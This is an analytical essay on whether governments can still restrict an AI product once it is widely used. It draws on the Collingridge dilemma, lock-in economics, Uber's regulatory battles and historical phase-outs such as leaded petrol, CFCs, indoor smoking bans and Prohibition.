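# Restricting an AI product after mass adoption

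## What it means for a restriction to come too late

Governments often restrict products that people already own or use. They order recalls of cars, add warnings to medicines and raise the age for buying tobacco. People in AI policy disagree about whether governments can do the same with an AI model or app once much of the public uses it. The answer affects how early safety rules have to come. A restriction is any rule or decision that removes a product, limits who may use it or removes some of its functions. Mass adoption is use by so many people or firms that a restriction disrupts a noticeable part of the public or the economy.

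Suppose a regulator learns that an app with 100 million users is harmful. It could still make the company show a warning, bar minors from using the app, or order the app off the market. Each order would meet different resistance, and some might work where others would not. An app with 100 million users is modest by now. ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI, reached that number less than two months after its launch in November 2022, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. Few legislatures can pass a law in that time, even without first collecting the evidence for it.

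### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, gave the classic account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can still control it but knows too little about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book quoted by Genus and Stirling (2018) in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. The Collingridge dilemma combines an information problem, that nobody can foresee the effects before wide use, with a power problem, that wide use makes the technology hard to change.

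Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed the systems widely. Even the abilities of a new model can surprise specialists. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in a mathematics test called FrontierMath when earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected those problems to remain beyond AI for several years. A laboratory can measure such a jump before release, but it has no comparable way to measure how 100 million people will use the model or how it will affect them.

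Collingridge calls the condition in the power half of his dilemma entrenchment. Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), describe it as a web of dependencies in which technologies come to rely on one another and each then keeps to its path. Collingridge studied large physical technologies, including nuclear power, high-rise housing and the American space shuttle, and traced their inflexibility to long lead times, large units, high capital requirements and specialised infrastructure. From the user's side, an app has little of this, and its maker can withdraw it in an afternoon. If software becomes entrenched, it does so mainly through the habits, files and working routines of the people and firms that use it, which are harder to observe than physical infrastructure.

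In the power half of his dilemma, Collingridge wrote of control becoming costly. Genus and Stirling report that he used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, and a government can decide to accept that cost. Later writers often go further. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) claims that change becomes "exceedingly costly or even impossible", and that AI systems that institutions have built into their routines, such as credit scoring or welfare assessment, become "too late to fix". But the same paper includes a case that is hard to square with this claim, in which a Dutch court ruled in 2020 that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. Collingridge himself thought societies could escape the dilemma if they favoured technologies they could correct later.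 As Liebert and Schmidt observe, he was also not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, so the dilemma doesn't give a date or a number of users at which control ends.

AI products complicate the timing further because the model inside an app changes while the app stays. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes the company's new capabilities as having "a direct route to customers through products they already use". A new model can therefore reach a very large public in its first week, when its effects are as unknown as those of any young technology, even though the app itself is well established. This is less of a problem for a regulator than it sounds, because few people rely on what is new yet in those first weeks, and the company may well still have the previous model to go back to.

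### From a warning to a ban

Regulators have a range of measures to choose from, running roughly from mild to severe.

| Restriction | What changes for users | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | They learn of the risk and keep the product | The company |
| Age limit | Minors lose access; adults may have to prove their age | The company or an app store |
| Removal of a feature | One function disappears | The company |
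| Forced change of owner | Possibly nothing they would notice | The owner and a buyer |
| Procurement ban | Public bodies, and sometimes their contractors, stop using the product | Government departments |
| Recall (withdrawal after release) | Everyone loses the product or the faulty version | The maker, and users who hold copies |
| Total ban | Everyone in the country loses lawful access | The maker, app stores, network operators, the courts |

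The order is rough because a measure can be hard on one party and easy on another. In a forced sale, the owner may lose the whole business while users carry on as before. A procurement ban is close to a total ban for a ministry but does not affect a household.

Lateness has to be judged separately for each measure. A regulator may find that it is too late to ban a harmful app, because too many people would fight or evade the ban, but that an order to switch off one feature for under-16s would still go through in a month. Losing the option of a ban matters little if that feature causes the harm, but if the whole product does, the narrower order may achieve very little.

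### Three ways to fail

A government may never adopt the restriction, which is political failure. A large user base is one possible cause, since many of a product's 100 million users vote, but there are others. The Just Security essay, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, attributes the caution of most states to a fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. It explains the absence of any ban on general AI by a similar fear and by the fact that the threat did not seem immediate. Both reasons would hold for a product with no users, so the failure of a proposal for a late restriction does not show that lateness was the cause. Governments also differ in what they will tolerate. China broke up technology companies between 2020 and 2023 while their shares lost trillions of dollars in value, a loss that Washington or Brussels, on the essay's reading, might not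 accept.

Administrative failure occurs when a rule has been adopted but nobody enforces it. The agency may lack inspectors, repeatedly postpone the deadline, or find that the rule describes a version of the product that the company has since replaced. That last difficulty is part of what scholars call the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Scale also makes enforcement harder. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a flaw in a widely used program for automated stock trading. Any remedy has to work across a very large number of actors and settings, and human officials may not be able to oversee them all.

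In a practical failure, the authorities enforce the rule but people evade it. They open accounts through another country, keep an old copy, or move to a product with the same defect. A restriction can still work despite some evasion, but how much depends on who causes the harm. If the app harms its own users and 90 million of the 100 million stop using it, the restriction has protected most of them. If the danger comes from a few hundred people who use the app to attack others, they are likely to be among the 10 million who stay, and the same rate of compliance achieves almost nothing.

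A restriction can survive all this and still accomplish little because the harm has already happened. A late restriction's remaining effect is the share of the harm it can still prevent. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for forceful intervention may therefore weaken over time, even as the information improves. They compare AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures do the most good before the disease has spread beyond containment. The comparison fits harms that keep spreading by themselves, such as a leaked database or a dangerous file that people copy, but it fits badly when each use of a product causes new harm. If an app gives teenagers dangerous advice, for example, switching it off after five years still protects those who would have asked it for advice later.

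### Control points

Whether a government can enforce a restriction at a tolerable cost depends largely on whether there is a control point, a party that can carry out the restriction for everyone at once, such as the company running the servers, an app store or a payment firm. Where one exists, the regulator can deal with a single firm instead of the 100 million users.

A hosted model has a built-in control point because it runs on computers that belong to its provider or the provider's partner. Users send questions to those computers and receive answers, but they never hold the model itself. The provider can therefore refuse requests from a particular country, block a category of questions, ask for proof of age or replace the model, and the change reaches every user at their next request.

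An open-weight model is different because its developer publishes files containing its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, copy and alter the files, and can run the model on their own hardware without sending requests through the developer. If the developer deletes the original, the copies will still work, including those from which someone has removed the safeguards by further training. A state can still forbid possession or use and prosecute the people it catches, but it has to find them one at a time.

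In practice, the difference between open-weight and hosted models is less clear. Many people lack the hardware to run a large open-weight model and use it through a company's servers, so a regulator can restrict their access through that company. A hosted model may run on servers in a country where the regulator has no authority. The regulator must then turn to app stores, payment firms or network operators in its own country, which can make access inconvenient but cannot change the model.

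Control points help against administrative and practical failure. They do not help when a government lacks the will to act, and they may make political failure more likely, because the company best able to carry out an order is usually the one that would lose the most from it and has the money to oppose it.

### Users and dependence

More people now use AI than the 100 million in the example. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI products in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% a quarter earlier. The share was 31.3% in the United States and 70.1% in the United Arab Emirates.

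Microsoft's method probably misses a good deal of AI use. Its estimate for late 2025 covered only selected AI websites and apps, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), and left out AI features inside other software, such as office programs and company systems. Coverage was also thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. For restriction, the missing software features matter more than the thin regional coverage, since people may rely on these features without knowing they use AI.

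OpenAI now says it reaches 2.5 million businesses. It announced one million in November 2025 in *1 million businesses putting AI to work*, which counted every organisation that actively pays for business use. By the end of July 2026 it had announced more than two million, according to CTV News. These are the company's own figures, and they count each business once, regardless of size.

None of these numbers measures dependence, which is what users would lose if the product vanished and they had to use the next best alternative. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes would lose a few minutes switching to Google's Gemini, which had 950 million monthly users in July according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026). An insurer that has built its claims handling on OpenAI's models could also switch, but it might have to rewrite and retest its software and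 retrain its staff while claims piled up. The insurer appears in the statistics as one business customer. If switching would cost it more than staying, even when a rival's model is better, the insurer faces lock-in.

Payment is a rough indicator of how much users depend on a product. Faisal puts the number of paying subscribers at more than 100 million, including business plans, or about one in twelve weekly users. That suggests that a large majority have made no great commitment. But a subscriber can move to a competitor within the hour, and a student who pays nothing may do all their coursework with the free version. OpenAI also says that people use its models "more deeply" as they gain confidence. It has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, dependence can keep growing after the number of users levels off.

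Dependence also varies with the scope of the restriction. If a regulator bans only ChatGPT, users still have Gemini as a substitute that meets most of the same need. They lose far more if the regulator bans every chatbot of that quality, because they are left with a search engine or a colleague's help. A regulator who wants to limit the disruption has reason to restrict a single product, but the harm may continue when its users switch to another.

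## The case that adoption makes restriction impossible

Some writers on AI hold that nobody can take back a technology once it is in wide use. *The Innovation Trap*, a March 2026 essay in Quillette, lists "deployment without reversal" among four traits of every major technology. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI with plastic, which manufacturers had built into packaging, medicine and transport long before scientists noticed debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972. It urges legislators to act before the same thing happens with AI.

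Both essays argue mostly by analogy, and the analogies are weaker than they seem. The plastics essay mentions a 2015 federal law against microbeads and local bans on plastic bags, so plastic has been restricted even though it can't be uninvented. A stronger case has to explain why restricting a product would get harder as it gains users. Economists and political scientists have described several mechanisms that could make it harder.

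### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, set out the best-known of them, and he published the model six years later in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Firms arrive one after another to replace their old equipment with one of two new technologies, A or B. Each firm chooses once and takes whichever offers it more at that moment. Half the firms, the R-firms, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-firms, prefer B. But each adopter also raises the payoff to the next, for instance because a technology improves as its makers learn from its use. If nA firms have already chosen A and nB have chosen B, the payoffs are:

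| Firm | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | In the example below |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-firm | aR + r·nA | bR + r·nB | 10 + nA against 7 + nB |
| S-firm | aS + s·nA | bS + s·nB | 7 + nA against 10 + nB |

The first term in each payoff is the firm's own preference, and r and s are the amounts each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. An S-firm abandons B once A's lead, nA − nB, exceeds (bS − aS)/s, because aS + s·nA is then larger than bS + s·nB. In the example, that threshold is 3.

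Suppose the first eight firms arrive in the order R, S, R, R, S, R, R, R. Each takes its favourite, so A has six adopters and B has two. The next S-firm finds that A offers 7 + 6 = 13 and B offers 10 + 2 = 12, so it takes A, although it would have chosen B in an empty market. The S-firm after that compares 14 with 12. R-firms already preferred A, so every firm now chooses it, and the gap grows by one with each adoption. The two technologies had equal chances at the start, and a few more S-firms early on would have given B the whole market.

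A government could have saved B after the eighth firm with a subsidy of slightly more than 1. Once A leads by 24, the subsidy must exceed 21 to win over an S-firm and 27 to win over an R-firm. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies have no effect on such a market after lock-in, though a large enough subsidy can still drive the leader out.

A ban on A is still possible in the model, but it would leave firms that would have chosen A worse off. If A disappears when its lead is 4, the next R-firm gets 9 instead of 16, a loss of 7. At a lead of 24, the loss is 27. Some of that loss would be temporary, because the firms that can no longer choose A all go to B and improve it. Arthur illustrates lock-in with an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. No driver can safely change sides alone, but a government can move all of them on the same day, as Sweden did in 1967.

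Chatbots fit the model only partly. A telephone is useless until other people have one, but one person's use of ChatGPT does little directly for anyone else. Later users benefit indirectly, from the revenue that pays for better models and from other companies' software that connects to the leading product. Arthur noted that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption level off. Something like this may be happening with chatbots, since Gemini has gained a very large audience while ChatGPT is still growing. Lock-in to one chatbot therefore looks fairly weak, but lock-in to chatbots as a class is more plausible and would hinder a regulator trying to restrict all of them.

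### What it costs a firm to leave

Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler than his model. People adopt a technology because it suits them, conditions change, and by then the users and the surrounding machinery have adapted to it. His examples include FORTRAN, a programming language from the 1950s, and the narrow gauge of British railways. Users can become tied to a technology this way even if new adopters gain nothing from earlier ones, as long as each user has spent money and effort that they cannot carry over to another product.

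Suppose an insurer has built its claims handling on OpenAI's models. Moving to a safer model would cost it €1 million in new software, testing and training, and would save €200,000 a year in errors. The switch would take five years to pay for itself, so the insurer may reasonably stay where it is. If a regulator orders it to switch, it must bear the €1 million cost and any problems during the switch. If the order had come before the insurer built anything, it would have cost the insurer only the difference in cost between the two products.

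Leaving costs more if all the customers have to do it in the same month, because they will be competing for the same engineers. Some of them may have no other model that can do the work.

It is hard to say how large these costs are for AI. Models take instructions in ordinary language, so much of what a firm has written for one model will mostly work on another, but the firm has to redo its testing. Advance notice also reduces the cost, because an insurer with three years to comply can switch when it would have replaced the system anyway. Switching costs are therefore a better argument against sudden restrictions than against restrictions imposed after mass adoption.

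### Users as voters

People who have committed themselves to something have a reason to defend it politically. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) reviews research on how government programmes create their own defenders, an effect scholars call policy feedback. For example, after Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand even better ones.

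Pierson also compares two attempts to reform pensions in the 1980s. In the American Social Security system, today's workers fund today's pensioners. A move to private savings would have forced one generation to pay for both its parents' retirement and its own, and Ronald Reagan could not restructure the system. In Britain, Conservative and Labour governments had alternated so often that no comparable earnings-related scheme had matured. Margaret Thatcher therefore faced a much smaller double payment, and she achieved a major shift to private pensions. Pierson attributes Reagan's failure only partly to lock-in, but few political comparisons come closer to a test of early against late reform.

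It is still a comparison of pension systems, which people pay into for decades, and no chatbot user has a comparable commitment. Pierson also conceded that nobody knew how often government programmes affect interest groups in this way, because the evidence consisted of illustrative examples.

Late restrictions may also meet more anger because of loss aversion, which means that people usually mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining the same thing. A safety rule introduced three years after a product's launch takes away something people use and will quickly miss, whereas the same rule introduced before launch would have withheld something nobody had used.

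Politicians can foresee this anger and avoid it. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2019) use "platform power" to mean the influence that companies such as Amazon and Google get from the tacit allegiance of their consumers. They argue that lawmakers hold back less because of lobbying than because they do not want to interfere with something voters use every day. This allegiance weakens when an event sets users' interests against the company's, or leads people to think as citizens rather than consumers, as happened to Facebook over privacy and elections. An AI company whose app harms its own users should therefore lose their protection sooner than one whose app harms other people.

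In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large, scattered groups organise badly, which is a reason to doubt that users have much political weight. Each of an app's 100 million users would gain if a proposed ban failed, but each can leave the protesting to others and still benefit, so most do nothing. A dozen newspaper publishers who want the ban each have far more at stake and can meet in one room, so by this logic they should usually win.

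Large groups can overcome the problem if members get something that outsiders do not. Pierson's example is the American Association of Retired Persons, which attracted members by selling them health insurance. An AI company can organise its users at less expense, because it can contact them through a screen they look at every day. It also stands to lose so much from a ban that it will pay for the campaign itself. Each user can then protest with a single tap. Olson's argument holds for users left to organise themselves, but it is much weaker when a company with an interest in the outcome organises them.

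### Growing before the law arrives

Some companies plan for this from the start. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) use the title term for businesses that make changing the law a significant part of their plan. Such a company enters a market where its service is illegal or of doubtful legality and tries to become "too big to ban" before the authorities act. If they do act, it calls on its customers for support.

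Their main example is Uber. The company subsidized fares in some cities, losing money but gaining customers who would complain if an official intervened. When Virginia's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, the company sent its customers the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote to him within days. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. In Illinois, 25,000 people signed a petition against a restrictive bill within an hour, and the governor eventually vetoed it.

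Uber's best-known victory came in New York in 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed to cap the growth of ride-hailing services. The company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed customers the 25-minute wait it said the cap would cause and directed them to a petition. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days, and the mayor dropped the cap.

Three years later the city council passed a cap by 39 votes to 6. Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018) reported that the number of ride-hailing cars had grown from 15,000 to more than 65,000, and that Uber had again written to millions of customers, though it fought less hard than before. The council stopped issuing most new licences for a year and set minimum pay for drivers. Its speaker admitted that the council had made the wrong decision in 2015.

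Those who believe that adoption prevents restriction can reply that the council took nothing away from existing customers. *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers* (Fleishman, 2018) reports that about 80,000 vehicles were providing 17 million rides a month, and the freeze let them continue. Uber pointed out that another 35,000 licensed vehicles were standing idle. Their reply is only partly convincing, because the 2015 plan would also have limited growth, and it failed when there were fewer than a quarter as many cars. By 2018, growth had brought Uber more opponents as well as more customers, because the harm had become visible. The streets were full, and taxi drivers who were losing their livelihoods regularly demonstrated outside City Hall.

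AI companies can copy Uber's strategy because they can reach their users as cheaply and many people like their products. Barry and Pollman note that the strategy fails for companies whose products people don't like. It may also work less well against a national government than against a city, where a few thousand emails can overwhelm an office.

### How far a law falls behind

A popular product can spread faster than legislators can pass a law to restrict it, even if its maker doesn't plan this. If the number of users doubles every D months and a bill takes T months to become law, the number of users will grow by a factor of 2^(T/D) in that time. If users double every six months and the bill takes two years, that factor is 2^4, or 16. A bill proposed when an app had 10 million users would become law when it had 160 million.

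ChatGPT grew faster than this in its first two months, but its growth has since been much slower, as the estimates below show. These use figures reported by Faisal, OpenAI and Microsoft and assume that growth continues at the same rate.

| What is growing | Recent change | Doubling time | Multiple after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hypothetical app | | 6 months | 16 |
| OpenAI's business customers | 1 million in November 2025 to 2.5 million in December 2026 | About 10 months | About 5 |
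| ChatGPT's weekly users | 900 million in February 2026 to 1.2 billion in December | About 2 years | About 2 |
| Share of the world's working-age people who use AI | 16.3% to 17.8% in one quarter | About 2 years | About 2 |

If a law on consumer chatbots were proposed today, the chatbots would thus have perhaps twice as many users in two years, far short of sixteen times as many. The increase would probably be smaller still, since a product with more than a billion users has less room to grow. The number of business customers is growing much faster, and these customers have the highest switching costs. The argument from speed is therefore strongest for newly launched products and for AI inside companies. It is fairly weak for the best-known chatbots, although their makers can still add a new function for all their users overnight.

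Legislators can also pause a product's growth while they work on a law. New York's freeze on new ride-hailing licences kept their number roughly constant and gave officials a year to study the effects of ride-hailing. A similar freeze on new customers for an AI product would keep their number from multiplying, provided that a government could agree on the freeze more quickly than on the law.

### Investors and suppliers

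A restriction would hurt the AI industry's suppliers as well as its users. According to an older theory of business power, which Culpepper and Thelen summarise, politicians spare companies for fear that investment and jobs will go elsewhere. Culpepper and Thelen thought this a poor explanation for the influence of Google and Facebook, which employed relatively few people and were unlikely to stop investing in their platforms because of a new rule. The theory may explain more about AI, because large models need data centres, specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so construction firms, chipmakers and power companies come to depend on continued demand for the models.

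Other companies sell products that run on someone else's model, much as independent sellers depend on Amazon to reach their customers. OpenAI's business customers presumably include many of these. If a regulator switches off the model, these companies lose the product they sell, while an ordinary business customer loses only a tool. A restriction that lowers the value of AI companies also lowers the value of pension funds that own their shares, and some savers in those funds will never have used a chatbot.

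Large investors and suppliers are few enough to avoid Olson's problem. They can organise without an app to prompt them, and a finance ministry will listen to them. But they don't always want the same thing. A ban on one company's model benefits its competitors' shareholders, and a chipmaker can sell to whoever takes over the customers. Investors and suppliers share an interest mainly when a restriction would cover the whole industry. Some governments will also accept the losses, as China did when it broke up its technology companies.

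### What the view predicts

If adoption prevents restriction, a government that tries to remove a popular product should fail, or should settle for a measure that doesn't affect existing users, such as a freeze on new licences. TikTok should be almost impossible to restrict in the United States, where it has an enormous audience. The same measure should pass more easily where few people use the product, whether in another country or in the same country a few years earlier. When a company withdraws a product voluntarily, protests from emotionally attached users should make it reverse the decision.

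Because of switching costs, restrictions on a widely used product should succeed mainly where users have a close substitute or a long time to adapt. Where they have neither, even a determined government should find the process slow and expensive, as with the removal of the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from telephone networks.

Pierson points out that lock-in often leads to an absence of conflict, because people stop regarding the alternatives as realistic. Any collection of attempted bans will therefore leave out the cases in which politicians saw no point in trying, and will make restriction look easier than it is. But no evidence could refute the claim that adoption makes restriction impossible if every successful ban counts as an exception and every ban that nobody attempts counts as confirmation. The most useful cases are those in which a government acted against a product that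 millions of people used and had no good substitute for. If the government removed the product and most users stayed away, adoption did not make restriction impossible in that case.

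## The case that widely used products can still be restricted

Governments have phased out several products that almost everyone used, including leaded petrol and the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. On one view, these cases show that mass adoption makes a product harder to restrict, as Collingridge argued, but not impossible.

A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose a product does €20 of harm per user each year, and replacing it costs each user €100 once. A restriction then pays for itself in five years, whether the product has one million users or 100 million, because total harm and total replacement cost both rise in proportion to the number of users. It takes longer only if each user becomes more dependent on the product, so that replacing it costs, say, €300. But the calculation leaves out politics. Companies and users may block a restriction even when its benefits far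 exceed its cost, so the view has to be tested against what governments have managed to do.

### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it cheaply raised octane, which stops fuel from igniting too early in the engine. Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead, according to Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history*. By the 1970s almost all petrol worldwide did too, according to the trade publication Petroleum Australia. People had known since antiquity that lead was poisonous, but convincing evidence that fairly low exposure reduces children's intelligence came only in 1979, according to *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*.

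The first American restriction came before that evidence and was meant to protect catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases and are destroyed by lead. New cars needed the converters from the 1975 model year, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made petrol stations offer unleaded fuel and made carmakers fit the new cars with fuel inlets that accepted only unleaded nozzles. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) reports that owners of older cars kept buying leaded petrol, that the market for it shrank as those cars wore out, and that lead levels in petrol had fallen by about 80% by the early 1980s.

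The Reagan administration then considered relaxing the limits, as small refiners and the makers of lead additives wanted. It changed its mind because federal health officials published alarming findings in 1982 and because several large refiners, which had already invested in doing without lead, realised that strict limits would hurt their smaller competitors. The EPA cut the limit for leaded petrol to 1.1 grams per gallon in 1982, 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. Refiners that used less lead than allowed could sell the difference to others and, from 1985, save it for later, which gave small refineries more time. A complete ban followed in 1996, when hardly any lead remained.

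Drivers noticed little of this. Refiners made up most of the lost octane by changing their processes and the rest with other additives. The EPA expected the 0.1-gram limit to cost $608 million in 1986. Its estimates of that year's savings from better children's health, reductions in other pollutants, and lower car maintenance and fuel costs total about $1.9 billion. It estimated another $5 billion or more in benefits from lower blood pressure in adults.

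Newell and Rogers attribute only 36% of the fall in lead use between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refiners, though that is still more than half a million tons. Much of the rest came from people replacing old cars, so the rule for new cars, which took nothing away from existing car owners, probably did more than the later and more contentious limits.

Shanghai began phasing out leaded petrol in 1997, and within a year the share of children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8% to 25.7%, according to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*. This is evidence against a claim made by George Rausch, an opponent of an earlier phase-out. He had argued that people would still have lead in their bodies if the government took it out of the air, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*. The University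 of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair* reports that lead in hair from 48 people fell a hundredfold over a century, but local smelters closed during the same period, so petrol cannot account for all of the fall. Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol in 2021. The UN Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021).

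### CFCs

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners, sprays and foam, and in the 1980s they made roughly a million tonnes a year. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had warned in 1974 that CFCs would destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The industry, led by the American company DuPont, disputed this for about a decade. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A year later DuPont, which had good prospects of selling the replacements for CFCs, accepted international limits.

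Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every country has since ratified it. Rich countries ended nearly all their CFC production by 1996, and poorer ones had until 2010. Rich countries also pay into a fund that helps the poorer ones comply. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund's next three years. It also says 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out so far.

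The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly than blood lead levels fell in Shanghai's children, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 in most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica (*Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

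The treaty also failed to stop some harmful emissions. Some factories made the chemical CFC-11 after 2010 without reporting it, and atmospheric monitoring detected the emissions. If most of the CFC-11 went into foam, which releases it slowly, the emissions would delay the ozone hole's recovery by about two years, according to simulations in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*. An exemption may do more damage. The treaty doesn't restrict ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% escapes, which would delay recovery over the middle latitudes by seven years. Hydrofluorocarbons, used as substitutes, don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them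 too, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) explains.

### Smoking indoors

Bans on indoor smoking restricted where people could smoke but left tobacco on sale. When Ireland banned smoking in pubs, restaurants and other workplaces in March 2004, about a quarter of its adults smoked. The first strong evidence that smoke harms bystanders had come in 1981, when the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women died of lung cancer more often if their husbands smoked heavily. Tobacco companies attacked that research, and Irish publicans predicted that the ban would ruin them.

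Smokers had no substitute for cigarettes indoors after smoking bans took effect, and they went outside to smoke. Goodman and colleagues tested the air in 42 Dublin pubs before and after Ireland's ban and found 83% fewer fine particles afterward. The effect on disease is less certain. Pell and colleagues found that nine Scottish hospitals admitted 17% fewer patients with heart attacks and related conditions after Scotland introduced its ban in 2006, while admissions in England, which had no ban yet, fell by 4%. But Sims and colleagues attributed only a 2.4% fall in emergency heart attack admissions to England's later ban.

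The authorities did not have to pursue every smoker, because the law made publicans responsible for what happened on their premises. Publicans could lose their licences, which gave them a reason to enforce the law. Several thousand of them served as control points, as a few hundred refineries had for petrol, though each publican controlled only one room.

### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcohol from January 1920 to December 1933, although drinking remained legal. Alcohol was at least as familiar as any chatbot is now. Americans of drinking age drank an average of 2.60 gallons of pure alcohol a year between 1906 and 1910, according to the magazine American Heritage. The ban still passed as a constitutional amendment, which requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

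Nobody recorded illegal sales during Prohibition, so economists have inferred how much people drank from deaths, arrests and hospital records. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel) estimates that consumption fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60–70% within several years. The libertarian Cato Institute cites an older estimate that purchases were only 20% lower by the late 1920s. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) found that the national ban reduced cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, by 10–20%.

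*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Miron, 1999) is more sceptical, concluding that the ban had a modest effect and may even have increased drinking. That is hard to reconcile with consumption of 0.97 gallons in 1934, the first full year after repeal. The ban can't explain the whole difference, because the Depression had left people with less to spend and drinking had started to fall before 1920. A lasting reduction of roughly a third seems most plausible.

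Prohibition partly worked, but it still collapsed. According to *From Prohibition to Regulation*, Americans violated the law openly and on a massive scale, bootleggers sold adulterated and sometimes poisonous alcohol, and the courts locked up many offenders. Public opposition grew, and after 1929 legal brewing was also expected to bring jobs and badly needed tax revenue. Prohibition is weak evidence that people ignore a ban on something popular, since many Americans drank less. It is better evidence that a ban may not last if a large part of the public resents it.

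### Candidate conditions for success

Five conditions might explain why three of these restrictions lasted and the fourth did not.

| Condition | Leaded petrol (US) | CFCs | Indoor smoking (Ireland) | Alcohol (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | About 250 refineries | A small number of chemical companies | No, but each publican was responsible | No; anyone could brew or distil |
| Acceptable substitute | Yes, at slightly higher cost | Yes, though some warmed the climate | None | None that was legal |
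| Visible harm | Only in blood tests and IQ scores | Only to instruments | Smoke visible, disease only in statistics | Yes |
| Gradual schedule | Yes, over two decades | Yes, with extra time for poorer countries | No, it applied from one day to the next | No, after a year's notice |
| Users keep the benefit | Yes | Yes | Mostly; they smoked outside | No |

The visibility of the harm is the weakest explanation for why restrictions succeed. Drunkenness was the most visible of the four harms, yet the law against alcohol was the only one that failed. The campaigns against lead and CFCs depended on measurement, which let officials quantify harms that nobody could see. A gradual schedule clearly helped small refineries, but Ireland succeeded without one. Ireland's restriction also worked without the market being limited to a few producers, although it did require someone on site who could be held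 responsible.

The condition that fits all four cases is that users keep most of what they wanted. Drivers wanted to drive and didn't care whether their fuel contained lead, whereas drinkers wanted the alcohol itself. A good substitute can meet this condition, and so can letting smokers step outside. Both keep dependence on the restricted thing low, however many people use it. Four cases are too few to prove this when there are five possible conditions, and the cases differ in other ways. For instance, lead, CFCs and tobacco smoke harmed people who had not chosen the risk, which may have made restrictions easier to defend.

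Substitutes also exist partly because of restrictions. Refiners adopted more equipment for replacing lead as the limits tightened, and DuPont had little reason to finish developing alternatives to CFCs while it could still sell CFCs. A regulator who won't act until a substitute exists may therefore wait a long time, because the restriction itself would have led companies to develop one.

For AI, these conditions favour narrow orders. If a regulator makes a company remove one dangerous function from a chatbot, most users keep what they came for, as drivers did. A ban on all capable chatbots would be closer to Prohibition, although people can't build frontier systems at home as they could make alcohol. People who run open-weight models at home could evade a ban more easily than bootleggers did, since copying a file takes no skill and is harder to detect than distilling.

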